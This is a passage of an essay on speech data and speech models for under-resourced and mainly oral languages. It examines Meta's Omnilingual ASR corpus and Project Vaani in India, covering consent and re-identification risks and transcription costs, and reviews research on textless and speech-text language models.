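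The 78 per cent figure also depends heavily on recordings of Bible readings. Keren and colleagues acknowledge that the New Testament readings largely determine their results by language, because no other collection covers so many languages. With their largest encoder and a CTC decoder, the average character error rate was 3.1 per cent on the Bible readings and 20.8 per cent on recordings of people answering questions in their own words. In another experiment, with the better decoder, the rates were 2.5 and about 13 per cent. The two sets cover different languages, so speaking style explains only part of the gap. Still, for many languages the published figure measures how well the system transcribes a man reading scripture, and there is no figure for women speaking in their own words.

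### Ten speakers and ten hours

The recordings of people answering questions come from the Omnilingual ASR Corpus, which Meta commissioned for this project. The plan was to record ten native speakers for an hour each in 350 to 400 languages. Local organisations recruited and paid the speakers, often in remote places. By the time of training, the corpus held 3,350 hours in 348 languages, close to the planned ten hours each. For some languages, the recruiters could not find ten speakers in time, so fewer people each recorded for longer.

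Meta supplied more than 1,500 survey-style prompts, such as whether it is better to have a few close friends or many casual acquaintances, and why. Speakers could skip any they disliked. Staff sometimes read the prompts aloud, so people who could not read could take part, although Keren and colleagues do not report how many did. Speakers also strayed from the prompts. One began by imagining life as a bird and ended by describing in detail how local species nest.

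That digression is the kind of knowledge a written collection might lack, and a Bible reading would not have included it. Keren and colleagues call this speech naturally occurring, but it was elicited. A question about friendship in general also invites a general explanation, and Scribner and Cole found that schooling improves such explanations. A farmer might have more to say about a particular friend who failed to return a hoe, but the instructions told speakers to leave out identifying information. That rule protects speakers, but it may also discourage them from telling the family histories and stories about known people that preserve much of an oral culture's past.

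Keren and colleagues trained models with and without the collection and another set of new recordings from Common Voice. Adding both sets reduced errors on the new recordings. In 13 languages that the rest of the training data already covered, the share of letters the model got wrong fell from 39.5 to 11.5 per cent. In languages new to the system, it fell from 47.0 to 22.6 per cent.

The 3,350 hours of commissioned recordings, however, amount to less than a thousandth of the 4.3 million hours of pre-training audio. Most of that audio appears to come from what Keren and colleagues describe only as a large internal collection, so it is unclear how many non-literate or offline people it includes. The commissioned corpus is also small as a record of what people know. At an ordinary speaking speed, ten hours per language comes to about 90,000 words, roughly the length of one novel. The recogniser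 learns from the corpus how to spell what people say. Someone could train a different model on the content, but so few answers would teach it little about how a community reasons.

Even identifying the languages was difficult. For 206 of them, Meta asked a second vendor to have speakers check a few samples, and 20 of those languages turned out to be mislabeled. Arabic and Fula varieties were especially hard to identify.

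### Only languages with a writing system

A language could enter the system only if it had an "established" writing system. Keren and colleagues mean one that people use frequently, that the community understands and that, ideally, a dictionary or grammar describes. Linguists' phonetic alphabets did not qualify, and neither did private ways of taking notes. (Signed languages were out because the system works from sound.)

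This rule makes engineering sense because a recogniser needs consistent transcripts. If five typists spell a word five ways, the model has no single spelling to learn, and its error rate rises whenever it outputs a spelling that differs from the test transcript. A phonetic alphabet would be more consistent, but hardly any speakers could read the result.

The rule does not exclude every predominantly oral language, because many of them have a script that few speakers use. It also led vendors to find established writing systems for some languages that Meta had not planned to include, and they recorded those languages too. It is hard to say how many languages the rule excludes, because ScriptSource, a reference site on the world's scripts, has too little information on 2,586 languages, some of which may well have a script.

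A language that nobody writes gets no recogniser, and its speakers cannot add one later with ten examples, because each example needs a transcript. One of Keren and colleagues' main arguments for the project is that many neglected languages are primarily oral, and that without speech recognition their folktales and political speeches remain available only as raw audio. But their own rule excludes languages with no writing at all, so the project cannot transcribe the recordings that are those languages' only record.

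In languages that do have a script, the rule removes less, but it puts other people between the speaker and the model, because those who speak a language best are not always comfortable writing it. Sometimes a typist on site prepared the transcript, and sometimes someone elsewhere typed up handwritten notes. Keren and colleagues found that each extra step made accurate transcription harder. The typists tagged laughter and hesitation, but the transcripts, like any others, lost the rhythm and melody of speech. A non-literate speaker who uses the finished system gets back text that a person or another program has to read to her.

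A model can still learn from speech in a language that has no written form. Meta could have trained the encoder on recordings of such a language, because that training needs no transcripts. Meta needed written languages because it set out to turn speech into text.

### Roosters, songs and second voices

Inspectors then checked the commissioned recordings and classed each fault as minor or critical. Mild breathing or an occasional cough was minor, while a crowing rooster, birdsong, street noise or a strong wind was critical. A second voice or singing in the background was always critical.

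Every language got at least a small check, and 279 were inspected thoroughly. Vendors fixed faulty recordings where they could, and Meta left out the rest. Meta lists long pauses as the most common critical fault, at 27 per cent of files, with background voices at 11 per cent and background noise at 9 per cent. These appear to be percentages of the faulty files, and they do not show how much speech Meta discarded.

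The engineers again had reasons for wanting recordings without background sound. Each transcript is supposed to match one speaker. If a neighbour adds a few words, the typist can leave them out, which teaches the model to ignore clear speech, or include them, which mixes two people's sentences. A song in the background raises the same problem. A rooster can drown out a consonant, and with only ten hours per language, there is little other speech to make up for it. Consent is another reason, since the neighbour may not have agreed to be recorded.

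Other people's voices are often part of a storytelling performance. In Akan storytelling, listeners interrupt the tale with songs called *mmoguo*. When a Mande bard in West Africa performs an epic, a second man may answer his lines with "naamu", roughly "yes". Under Meta's rules, a vendor would probably have had to silence these people or lose the recording. The same would apply to a neighbour who contradicts an older woman's advice at the edge of a field. A model trained on recordings of one person alone in a quiet place, talking about a question from a list, has little chance to learn how people in the group argue with each other.

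The rule on noise looks easier to relax than the rule on voices. Keren and colleagues sorted their test recordings by estimated background noise. With the better decoder, average character error rates were 10 per cent or less at every noise level except the noisiest 1 per cent of recordings, in languages with little data as well as those with much. That decoder had also learned from noisier collections, so the result does not prove that background noise is harmless in training. But Meta had earlier accepted Bible recordings with background music, which were the only version available for 38 per cent of the languages in MMS, and the Malian team behind Kunkado kept background noise on purpose. People who work outdoors will use a recogniser outdoors, so a strict rule against outdoor sounds makes the training data less like the conditions in which they need it.

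### The argument that doing nothing also harms

Keren and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers avoid small languages for fear of exploiting the people who speak them, but argue that leaving a language out is also a decision that harms its speakers. They go without dictation, subtitles and voice search, their recorded heritage stays hard to search, and young people have one more reason to switch to a bigger language. Keren and colleagues think researchers should address the ethical risks by working with communities, paying speakers and releasing the models openly so that people can adapt them.

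The critics they cite include Steven Bird, a linguist who works with Aboriginal communities in northern Australia. In *Must NLP Be Extractive?* (2024), he argues that most of the world's languages are oral vernaculars, whose speakers use a larger "contact language" to deal with outsiders. He thinks speech recognition belongs in the contact languages, and that outsiders working in the vernaculars should start from what the local people want to do, which may not involve transcripts.

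The point about inaction is a good reply to anyone who would do nothing, but Bird does not propose that. He disagrees with Meta about who chooses the goal. His argument is persuasive for a village of 2,000 people who all speak a regional language as well, but weaker for Zarma, which has several million speakers, some of whom speak nothing else. Keren and colleagues report that health workers in Nigerian clinics use the system to transcribe Hausa, which fits Bird's view rather well because Hausa is a contact language for tens of millions of people.

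Consent is better established for the commissioned corpus than for the radio archives, because its speakers knew they were being recorded and were paid. Keren and colleagues admit that payment can put pressure on poor people to take part, although they saw no sign of it. They also admit that others could use the same models for surveillance or unwanted moderation. Payment gives the speakers no say in how their recordings are used. Anyone can download the recordings, and a speaker who regrets taking part cannot retrieve the copies.

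*Dealing with the Hard Facts of Low-Resource African NLP* (2025) points out that Meta released only part of its transcribed speech. Meta also did not release the internal collection used to train the encoder, so people outside the company cannot check whose voices it contains or what those speakers agreed to.

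## Project Vaani and recording India by district

The Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in Bengaluru, its technology park ARTPARK and Google started Project Vaani in 2022. The project works from a list of districts, whereas Meta worked from a list of languages. Vaani aims to collect 150,000 hours of speech from about a million people across all 773 districts of India and transcribe 15,000 of those hours, according to Hugging Face's *HuggingFace, IISc partner to supercharge model building on India's diverse languages* (2025). Google funds the project, and anyone may use the recordings.

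### Pictures instead of sentences

Prasanta Kumar Ghosh, the IISc engineer who leads Vaani, compares India's languages to a colour wheel in *Our Languages, Our Data* (2023), an article in the institute's magazine, Kernel. Neighbouring languages shade into each other, so any list has to divide them at borders that speakers may not recognise, and a collector who follows the list misses whatever is not on it. Vaani therefore aims to collect 200 hours of speech from each district, in the languages people there speak at home, and records the name each speaker gives their language.

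The language names need some tidying afterwards. Project Vaani's website, *Capturing the language landscape for an inclusive digital India*, once listed Khortha, Khorth and Khorthkhotta as separate languages, but the current release has only Khortha. The project still gives the number of languages in the current release as 105 in one place and 106 in another.

Each speaker describes a set of pictures, so no one needs to be able to read. The problem with reading tasks emerged in RESPIN, another IISc project, in which people read out sentences about farming and finance. In Kishanganj, a district on the border of Bihar and West Bengal, older people spoke the local dialect best, but many of them could not read. Younger people could read the sentences, but often with Hindi or Bhojpuri influence. A reading task thus favours the people whose speech is least typical of the dialect.

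By 2026 the team had enrolled 158,441 speakers in 165 districts, 21 per cent of the planned number. The current release has 31,255 hours of speech, or about 12 minutes per speaker, with transcripts for 2,043 hours (6.5 per cent). Hindi makes up 48 per cent of the audio, and 26 of the 105 languages have less than an hour each. Bhili has about three hours, from two districts, although Karya, one of the companies that collect recordings for Vaani, says millions of people speak it.

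### How much place matters

To test whether it matters where speech is recorded, the team trained nine versions of OpenAI's Whisper, each on Hindi from a single state, and tested every version on Hindi from all nine states. The versions tended to do better on nearby states than on distant ones, even though all the speakers had called their language Hindi. The experiment cannot show exactly how much accuracy falls with distance, because the amount of training speech ranged from 130 hours in Bihar to 4.5 in Andhra Pradesh.

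In *Mapping Geographical Variation in Indic Speech*, Kumar J, Basu and colleagues (2026) trained a small version of Whisper to identify a speaker's language and district from speech alone, using about three hours of recordings for each of 386 combinations of the two. When tested on new speakers, the model chose the right district from 165 options 47 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for random guessing. Some of this accuracy could come from recording equipment or surroundings, which may also differ between districts, but the result fits the Hindi experiment.

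However, some of the languages are harder to tell apart than others. The team also trained a model to identify the language of a clip and scored it by F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that falls when the model misses clips in a language or wrongly assigns other clips to it. The score was 99 for Garo, a north-eastern language unrelated to Hindi, but only 26 for Hindi and 21 for Maithili, which is spoken mainly in Bihar. This is consistent with the colour wheel, and it means that two neighbours who speak almost identically may appear in the data under different language names.

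Training on Vaani substantially improved speech recognisers, which before this training often wrote the smaller languages in the wrong script or repeated invented phrases. This is encouraging for people who want to use a phone by voice. For Chakma and Bhojpuri, though, the team had only Vaani's own recordings to test on, so it is unclear how well the improved systems would handle a Chakma speaker asking about a late pension payment.

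### Who the speakers are

ARTPARK-IISc's *Vaani*, the dataset's public description, describes it as "India-representative" and as varied in education as well as geography. Collecting roughly equal hours from each district is a sensible way to find rare languages, but it does not produce a cross-section of the Indian population. Longding, a hill district in Arunachal Pradesh with about 57,000 people at the 2011 census, has 210 hours of recordings, while North 24 Parganas, next to Kolkata, has 220 hours for about 10 million people. This is partly why the collection has 121 hours of Wancho, a language spoken in and around Longding.

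Recruiters also recorded each speaker's schooling, age and economic position. The published recordings carry no schooling field, but the team has released totals:

- **Schooling:** 38 per cent had finished twelfth grade, 34 per cent were graduates and 15 per cent had finished tenth grade. The remaining 13 per cent combines postgraduates with everyone who left school earlier.
- **Age:** 61 per cent were in their twenties. Under 4 per cent were in their sixties, and 0.15 per cent were 70 or older.
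- **Gender:** 53 per cent were women.
- **Economic position:** 26 per cent placed themselves in the lowest two of six classes.

At least 87 per cent of the speakers had therefore completed ten years of school. At the 2011 census, about a quarter of Indians aged seven and over could not read and write, and only about one adult in twelve had a degree. Schooling has spread since then, and people in their twenties have had more of it than their parents, but the speakers are still unusually educated. The method would have let the elders of Kishanganj take part, but it has mostly recorded people who could have read the sentences. The team's lowest category is primary schooling, and the totals do not show how many speakers could not read.

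The likely reason is recruitment. Vaani pays companies to find speakers. Karya's share was 24,000 people in 30 districts, about 800 per district, for 15 minutes each. Local coordinators who have to find 800 people will naturally turn first to students and others who are easy to reach and comfortable with a phone. Karya says it ensures "fair compensation for data collectors", which leaves unclear what the speakers earned. A quota for people who never went to school, like the quota for districts, would address the problem directly. It would cost more, because coordinators would have to visit people at home and explain the project aloud.

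Without a schooling field, outside researchers cannot check whether a speech recogniser makes more mistakes with people who had little schooling. The project could run that comparison itself and publish the error rates for each group, without adding another personal detail to each published recording.

### What people say about a picture

One of the website's sample sentences, in the coastal language Malvani, means roughly "and small and large plants are kept for decoration". Describing pictures is good for collecting everyday vocabulary, including local words for tools, food and clothes. Speakers also choose their own words and sentence order, which they can't do when reading aloud.

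Describing pictures covers only a small part of what people do with language. It rarely requires someone to refuse a request, bargain, give an order or explain what to do if the rain comes late. If a collector showed the millet farmer in Niger a photograph of a field, she might say that a woman is bending over short plants. She might also say that the woman sowed too early, and that her own aunt lost a harvest that way. A model could learn something about how she reasons from the second remark, but the task doesn't require her to make it.

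Vaani's checks also favour the first answer. Reviewers from the speaker's district listen to at least one clip from every speaker, a tenth of the clips that pass the automated checks, and any that software has flagged. They confirm that one person is speaking, that the clip is about the picture and that it contains no identifying information. If the farmer named her aunt and the village, her clip could be rejected both for straying from the picture and for identifying people. Some stories no doubt get through, but a dispute needs at least two speakers, and a stranger's photograph does not provide the occasion for a prayer or a funeral song. These rules resemble those for Meta's survey-style prompts and protect speakers' privacy in the same way.

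Other Indian collections use different methods. *IndicVoices* (Javed, Nawale and colleagues, 2024) describes 7,348 hours of speech from 145 districts, of which 17 per cent, or about 1,250 hours, is conversation. It covers only the 22 languages that India's constitution lists. The ISLRN's *Gram Vaani data set* (2019) is closer to naturally occurring speech. Its 130 hours come from a discussion forum that people in Bihar, Jharkhand and Madhya Pradesh call by ordinary telephone. They listen to messages and record replies, so they need neither the internet nor the ability to read. Callers choose what to say and whom to answer, which makes the forum a much better source of local argument than speech prompted by pictures. But only 20 to 25 per cent of callers are women. Vaani's recruiters reached women far more successfully, so a project to record women's arguments would probably have to combine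 the two methods, with recruiters inviting women to a forum where the women choose the subject.

### Finding a speaker by voice and postcode

Each published recording comes with the speaker's state, district, postcode, gender, stated language and other languages spoken. The project replaces names with codes and tries to remove identifying remarks. India has about 19,000 postcodes, so an average one covers more than 70,000 people, which seems large enough to make a speaker hard to identify by postcode alone.

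A speaker could be identified by voice, and the details attached to each clip make such a search far easier. Suppose someone has an old voice message from a woman and wants to know whether she is in the collection, and his software wrongly matches one in every thousand pairs of different speakers. Searching all 158,441 speakers would produce about 158 false matches, too many to be useful. Districts have about 960 speakers on average, so searching only hers would produce about one false match, or about 0.5 if he searched only the women. In a postcode with 100 recorded speakers, he would expect a false match only one time in ten. The error rate here is an assumption, and poor recordings would raise it.

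Rare languages narrow the set of possible speakers further. At Vaani's average recording time per speaker, a language with less than an hour of audio has about five speakers or fewer in the whole collection. Neighbours might be able to guess who one of them is from language, gender and postcode alone.

For most people, a match would reveal little more than how they describe a picture, but it could matter a great deal to a woman who has moved away from a violent husband, because the postcode shows roughly where she was living when she was recorded. The team warns that others could clone the voices and impersonate the speakers, and twelve minutes of speech is more than current cloning software needs. Hugging Face, which hosts the data, recommends it for building systems that identify speakers.

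Publishing the district without the postcode would reduce the danger, and researchers who study variation between districts would lose nothing. Some danger would remain, because models like the one Kumar J and colleagues trained can often guess a speaker's district from their voice, even if the speaker never took part in the project, such as an anonymous caller to a radio phone-in.

The project says it collects recordings with consent. A speaker can easily understand that she is describing pictures so that phones will understand her language. She is less likely to foresee that her recordings could help build software that estimates where an unknown caller lives. The project knows who downloads the files from it, because users must log in, share their contact details and accept its conditions. But its Creative Commons licence allows anyone to copy, adapt and sell the material if they give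 credit, so nobody can retrieve all the copies, whatever India's data-protection law entitles a speaker to ask of the project.

Ghosh wants the data open, with good reason. He objects to "colonising data" and says Indian researchers had to pay foreign agencies thousands of euros for recordings of Indian languages. Open data removes that charge for Google as well as for a start-up in Patna, but it doesn't give the speakers any more control over the data.

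### What it costs to write speech down

Most speech recognisers cannot learn to produce text from the 29,212 hours of audio that Vaani has not transcribed. The best measurement of the work needed to transcribe languages that few people write comes from Mali. *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages* (Diarra, Coulibaly and Leventhal, 2025) reports a study of Bambara at the RobotsMali laboratory. Ten people with native proficiency corrected a recogniser's draft transcripts of clips averaging 2.2 seconds. They completed 53.6 hours of audio in 25 working days, and the researchers estimated that each hour of speech took 36 hours of labour.

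The transcribers worked at home, where power cuts and poor connections slowed them, so the researchers watched three of them for a day in a laboratory. Even there, the work took about 30 hours per hour of audio, ranging from 26 to 35.5. This lower figure comes from only 45 minutes of finished audio, while the field figure assumes that everyone worked eight hours a day. Kunkado's 32 hours of labour per hour of radio falls between the two.

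| Kind of transcription | Hours of labour per hour of speech |
|---|---|
| English, professional service | 3 to 6 |
| Bambara, correcting a draft in the laboratory | 30 |
| Bambara, correcting a draft at home | 36 |
| Bambara, earlier project with offline transcription | 60 |
| Language without a writing system, sounds noted by linguists | 30 to 120 |

All nine transcribers who answered a survey had been to university, but six had studied written Bambara for less than three years, because Malian schools teach in French. The transcribers had to decide how to spell sounds in a script they did not use every day, while allowing for differences of dialect. Diarra and colleagues conclude that low literacy in Bambara is the main cause of the delay. The comparison with English supports this conclusion, although five of the nine were also new to online annotation, and a more experienced team might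 be faster.

Transcribing the rest of Vaani would take 880,000 to 1.05 million hours at the Bambara rates, or roughly 440 to 525 years of full-time work for one person. That estimate is too high for the collection as a whole, because about 85 per cent of the audio is in 14 languages that Indian schools widely teach, such as Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and English. If people could transcribe these at the English rate, the 24,800 untranscribed hours would take 74,000 to 149,000 hours of work. The other 91 languages have only 4,400 untranscribed hours, but these would take 132,000 to 158,000 hours at the Bambara rate. The smaller languages could therefore need as much work as the large ones, or more, for less than a fifth as much speech. Some of them, such as Mizo, should be quicker because they have many practised readers, but others could be even slower because they have no speech recogniser to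 produce a first draft.

Transcription is already uneven. Fifteen languages have practically none, and Manipuri has less than half an hour of transcribed speech out of 207 hours of audio. The project's rules may add to the imbalance by leaving people who mix languages with fewer transcripts. Transcribers mark words from a language they do not know, and the project rejects a transcript if such words make up more than a quarter of it. Software also flags transcripts that a language model scores as improbable. A reviewer can approve them, but transcripts of an unusual dialect are more likely to need that review.

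Many words have more than one legitimate spelling, so even a careful transcript is only one acceptable version. In *Vaani Benchmark V1.0*, Pulikodan, Basu and colleagues (2026) therefore had three people independently transcribe each clip in a Hindi test collection from 102 districts. They found that comparing a speech recogniser's output with a single transcript overstates its errors. Using three transcripts matters most where spelling is least settled, but it triples the transcription labour.

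Vaani's final target is to transcribe 15,000 of 150,000 hours of speech, so nine-tenths would remain as audio only. Developers can still use that audio for self-supervised pre-training, and each clip comes with the picture the speaker was describing. Pulikodan and colleagues use such pairs to test whether a model can find the right picture from a spoken description. A model trained on these pairs could connect spoken words with things in the world without anyone having to write the words down, at least for things in the pictures the project chose.

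## Language models that learn from speech rather than text

A language model that learned directly from sound could use the recordings that Project Vaani has not transcribed, and recordings in languages without a writing system. If the recordings included the millet farmer's conversations with her neighbours, the model might learn what they know about sowing as well as what Zarma sounds like. So far, though, the speech models with the most knowledge have learned most of it from text.

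### Where the answer comes from

Suppose a farmer asks in Zarma whether to sow again after ten dry days. Developers have three main ways to build a system that replies aloud: they can chain a speech recogniser, a text model and a synthetic voice; connect a speech encoder to a text model; or use a textless model.

In a chain, training the recogniser on more Zarma improves only the transcript of her question. The whole answer, including any judgement that buying seed is better than borrowing it, comes from the text model. Omnilingual ASR could be the recogniser without changing the text model.

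In a joined model, a small network called the adapter converts the speech encoder's vectors into the kind that the text model uses for words, so the question doesn't have to be written down. Sy, Doucouré and colleagues built the first such model for Wolof, a language of Senegal, and described it in *Speech Language Models for Under-Represented Languages* (2025). They gathered 1.4 terabytes of Wolof audio from public websites, preferring spontaneous talk to reading aloud. Software then separated speech from other sounds, told the speakers apart, and kept only clips of 3 to 30 seconds with a high estimated sound quality, which left 860 hours. The three-second minimum probably removed many of the short replies that listeners use to encourage or contradict a speaker.

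The team used these hours to continue training HuBERT, an encoder that had learned from 960 hours of English audiobooks. After training on a further 98 hours of transcribed Wolof, the new encoder got 35.7 per cent of words wrong. The original English encoder, trained on the same transcribed speech, got 39.5 per cent wrong, and one that had learned from 65,000 hours of African speech, only about 0.1 per cent of it Wolof, got 41.1 per cent wrong. Joining the new encoder to a text model lowered its error rate to 29.1 per cent. Some of the remaining errors may be legitimate alternative spellings, because Wolof spelling is not standardised.

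No open text model existed for Wolof, so Sy and colleagues adapted the open model Qwen2.5. They trained it on about 2 billion word fragments from English-Wolof translations and Wolof websites to try to carry its English knowledge over into Wolof. When they joined it to the encoder, they froze both and trained only the adapter.

About a third of the transcribed training speech came from a collection on farming in Senegal. The encoder and adapter could learn from those recordings how Wolof farming words sound, but the recordings could not change the text model. Sy and colleagues tested only transcription and translation. If somebody extended the system to give farming advice, that advice would come from Qwen2.5's training text and from Wolof websites, even though farmers' speech had helped to build the system.

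Developers can train the text model on speech instead of freezing it, which lets it learn from some of what people say. The textless design takes this furthest by learning from speech without text.

### A model trained only on audiobooks

Lakhotia, Kharitonov and colleagues at Facebook set out the textless design in *On Generative Spoken Language Modeling from Raw Audio* (2021). They sorted speech into 50, 100 or 200 sound units and merged immediate repeats, so 10, 11, 11, 11, 21 became 10, 11, 21. They trained a language model on 6,000 hours of English audiobooks to predict these units, and a synthesiser turned its predictions back into sound. They trained the models only on recordings, but used text to choose and test them.

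The model trained on speech learned very little about English. One test measured whether it gave a real word such as "brick" a higher probability than an invented one such as "blick". The best version did so in 69 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 97 per cent for a model trained on transcripts. The speech it generated contained recognisable English words and stayed grammatical for a few words at a time. One sample began "but it is attendant from the people to defend himself from this information".

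When set to favour the most probable continuation, the model produced garbled versions of a notice that volunteers read at the start of LibriVox audiobooks, including "this is a lipper vox" and "in the public domain". This is a failure, but it also shows that a textless model can learn content from recordings alone, in this case the content they repeated most. Recordings of farmers would contain other content that speakers repeat, including proverbs.

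Textless models are better at the parts of conversation that a transcript leaves out. In *Generative Spoken Dialogue Language Modeling*, Nguyen, Kharitonov and colleagues (2022) trained one on 2,000 hours of conversations with each speaker on a separate channel. It generated both sides at once, with laughter, and took turns more naturally than a chain that used text. If the farmer's neighbour interrupts her to disagree, a textless model could learn the timing and tone of the interruption, but it would need a much better grasp of the words to learn why the neighbour disagrees.

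Lakhotia and colleagues point out that children learn to speak years before they read, which shows that a language can be learned without text. But children also see and handle the things people talk about and get replies when they speak, none of which is available to a model trained on audiobooks.

### How much more computing speech needs

Perhaps textless models only need to be bigger. Cuervo and Marxer (2024), in *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models*, trained more than 50 of them on English, with between 20 million and 823 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They fitted the results to a formula that other researchers had developed for text models:

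L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

In the equation L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, L is the model's average error in predicting the next unit, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of units in the training data. E is the error that would remain if N and D were unlimited, and A and B are constants. The exponents α and β determine how quickly the last two terms shrink as N and D grow. Doubling the data reduces the last term by 22 per cent for text, where β is about 0.35, but by only 15 per cent for speech, where β is about 0.24.

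Cuervo and Marxer also tested what the models could do with language. In each test, a model had to give the better of two options a higher probability. The grammar test paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one. The topic test paired the real ending of a short story with the ending of an unrelated story. The story test used a false ending that fitted the topic but not common sense. Until scores approach their ceiling, they follow a simple rule:

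score ∝ C^γ, where C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the amount of computing used in training, and γ says how fast the score rises with it.

Take a text model and a speech model that both pick the grammatical sentence 60 per cent of the time, and give each ten times more computing. For text γ is 0.066, and 10^0.066 is about 1.16, so the text model's score rises to about 70 per cent. For speech γ is 0.021, and 10^0.021 is about 1.05, so the speech model reaches only 63 per cent. To reach 70 per cent as well, the speech model needs 10^(0.066 ÷ 0.021) = 10^3.14 times more computing, or about 1,400 times. The same calculation for all three tests gives:

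| Test | γ for text | γ for speech | Extra computing speech needs to match a tenfold increase for text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.066 | 0.021 | about 1,400 times |
| Topic | 0.039 | 0.025 | about 36 times |
| Story | 0.046 | 0.017 | about 500 times |

Cuervo and Marxer summarise this as linguistic ability growing up to three orders of magnitude more slowly in speech models than in text models. That figure comes from grammar, the worst of the three tests, and covers a single tenfold increase in a text model's compute. To match the gain from a second tenfold increase, a speech model would need another 1,400-fold increase in its own compute.

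For most languages, developers would run out of recordings before they ran out of money. Cuervo and Marxer found that developers should divide extra computing about equally between a larger model and more data, so 1,400 times more computing requires about 37 times more speech. A team that started with the 860 hours of Wolof would need about 32,000 hours, slightly more than Vaani has released for all its languages together. Training on the same recordings several times would help for a while, but it wouldn't add new stories or arguments.

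These estimates are highly uncertain in both directions. Scores level off near their ceiling, so the true requirement for matching text could be higher. But Cuervo and Marxer kept some training settings the same at every size, which usually handicaps larger models, so the requirement could also be lower. All the models learned English, and the exponents may not be the same for Zarma.

The speech-only models also depended on writing. Of the 160,000 hours in the collection, 72,000 were short synthetic stories that software had read aloud from existing text. Training on these stories improved the models' choice of endings more than training on the same amount of audiobooks did. Cuervo and Marxer suspect that this is because a whole story fits into the stretch of speech the model can take in at once. That stretch is roughly a dozen sentences, which is too short for an epic that lasts all evening.

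### Borrowing from a text model

Results look much better when developers start from a text model and train it on a mix of speech and text, a method called interleaving. In *Scaling Analysis of Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models*, Maimon, Hassid and colleagues (2025) used a speech recogniser to transcribe English recordings and estimate when each word began and ended. They then replaced some stretches of each sentence with sound units. In "the cat sat on the mat", for example, "sat on" might become units while the rest stays as text. To predict what comes next in such a mixture, a model has to connect the units with written words.

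With a fixed amount of computing, their best model had 7 billion parameters and trained on 4.2 billion units and word fragments. Cuervo and Marxer's formula for speech alone would have recommended 463 million parameters and 72 billion units, about 17 times more data. A final model, trained with somewhat more computing, gave these results:

| Test (guessing gives 50%) | Best speech-only model | Interleaved model | Text model | People |
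|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 61.3% | 59.8% | 80.0% | not reported |
| Topic | 78.0% | 88.3% | 97.5% | 90.2% |
| Story | 56.7% | 66.7% | 76.2% | 79.9% |

The speech-only, text and human scores come from Cuervo and Marxer. The interleaved model is much better at telling which ending makes sense but no better at spoken grammar. One would expect this pattern if the text model contributes knowledge of the world while the sound units remain hard to process.

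*Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (Sternberg, Maimon and Adi, 2026) reports more direct signs of this inside the models. A network processes its input in layers, and the researchers checked which word or sound unit each layer's vectors most resembled. In a model built on Meta's Llama 3.2, the earliest layers resembled sound units, most of the middle layers resembled text, and the last few returned to sound. For 62 per cent of the words in the test prompts, the written form of the word was among the ten closest matches at some point, although nobody had trained the model to transcribe. When a synthetic voice said "The capital of the United Kingdom is", the written word "London" appeared in the middle layers.

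This hidden transcription depended on both earlier text training and interleaving speech with text. The researchers could recover 49 per cent of words from their own version, which combined an already trained text model with interleaved data. They could recover 2 per cent when the model had the same data but no earlier text training, and 4 per cent when a text model was trained on speech and text without interleaving. Models with more hidden transcription also tended to choose true statements over false ones more often (a rank correlation of 0.70, where 1 would mean the same order on both measures).

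Sternberg and colleagues did not test whether the transcription causes the better answers, so the correlation could have other explanations. Still, the simplest reading of both studies is that the model turns spoken words into something close to text and then draws on what it had learned from writing. The amounts of training data also fit this reading, since the 84,000 hours of real speech that Maimon and colleagues used contain under a billion words, while the text models they started from had already learned from trillions of word fragments.

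### Speech without sound units

Sorting speech into a few hundred units throws away detail, so researchers at Apple tried to do without them. Ramapuram, Dhekane and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models*, represent speech as the strength of 80 pitch bands, measured 80 times a second. Their models use diffusion, the method behind many image generators. In training, the software gives the model ten seconds of speech intact and mixes random noise into the next thirty:

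noisy speech = √a × speech + √(1 − a) × noise

The speech is almost clean when a is close to 1 and almost pure noise when a is close to 0. The model learns to recover the original speech from any such mixture. To generate new speech, it starts with noise and removes a little at a time.

The results followed much the same trend as those for sound units. Error fell predictably with more computing, and the order of consonants and vowels came closer to that of real speech. Most measures of audio quality reached the level of real recordings after relatively little training, so the output sounded realistic long before it was coherent. Ramapuram and colleagues report that, by the usual tests, existing textless models have the language ability of a three- to four-year-old child.

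The team then trained a model with 16 billion parameters on tens of millions of hours of conversation. The model produces expressive conversations in several languages, but it still cannot stay coherent for long. Ramapuram and colleagues conclude that making such models larger is impractical with today's computing and speech data, unless researchers find a better way to represent or model speech, or combine it with text.

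The team's own results give some reason not to treat this as final. The team had used the smaller models to estimate the lowest error that any amount of data and computing could achieve, but the largest model went below it. The limit therefore applied only to a particular design, and a better design may lower it again. But the largest model also received input from Whisper's encoder, which had learned from speech paired with transcripts, so some of the improvement may still come from text.

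Apple's account of its data also shows how hard it is to find out whose speech such models learn from. Ramapuram and colleagues say that the recordings came from publicly accessible sources, last about half an hour on average and are roughly 60 per cent English. The recordings have no metadata, so the team had to use Whisper even to estimate which ones were in English. Nobody can tell from this how many speakers were non-literate, and the same is true of most of the audio used to train Omnilingual ASR.

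### When there is no text to borrow

Interleaving requires transcripts with the time of each word and a text model trained in the language. An unwritten language has neither. Developers could still mix its sound units with English text, but the method works because the same word appears sometimes as sound and sometimes as writing. Cuervo and Marxer note that it is not yet known how well knowledge transfers from a text model to speech in a different language. If it transfers poorly, they think textless models could still be attractive for languages with few resources, despite the cost.

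When a language has little written text, a related written language can partly fill the gap. Taiwanese Hokkien has about 15.8 million speakers and several writing systems, none of them in general use. *Speech-to-Speech Translation For A Real-world Unwritten Language* (Chen, Tran and colleagues at Meta, 2022) describes a system that translates between spoken English and spoken Hokkien. Few people speak both languages, so the team used written Mandarin as an intermediate, because it is related to Hokkien and many Hokkien speakers know it. For some of the training data, bilingual people translated Mandarin text into Hokkien, wrote it in a mixture of Chinese characters and Roman letters, and read it aloud. Other data came from Hokkien television dramas with Mandarin subtitles, which translators or software could turn into English.

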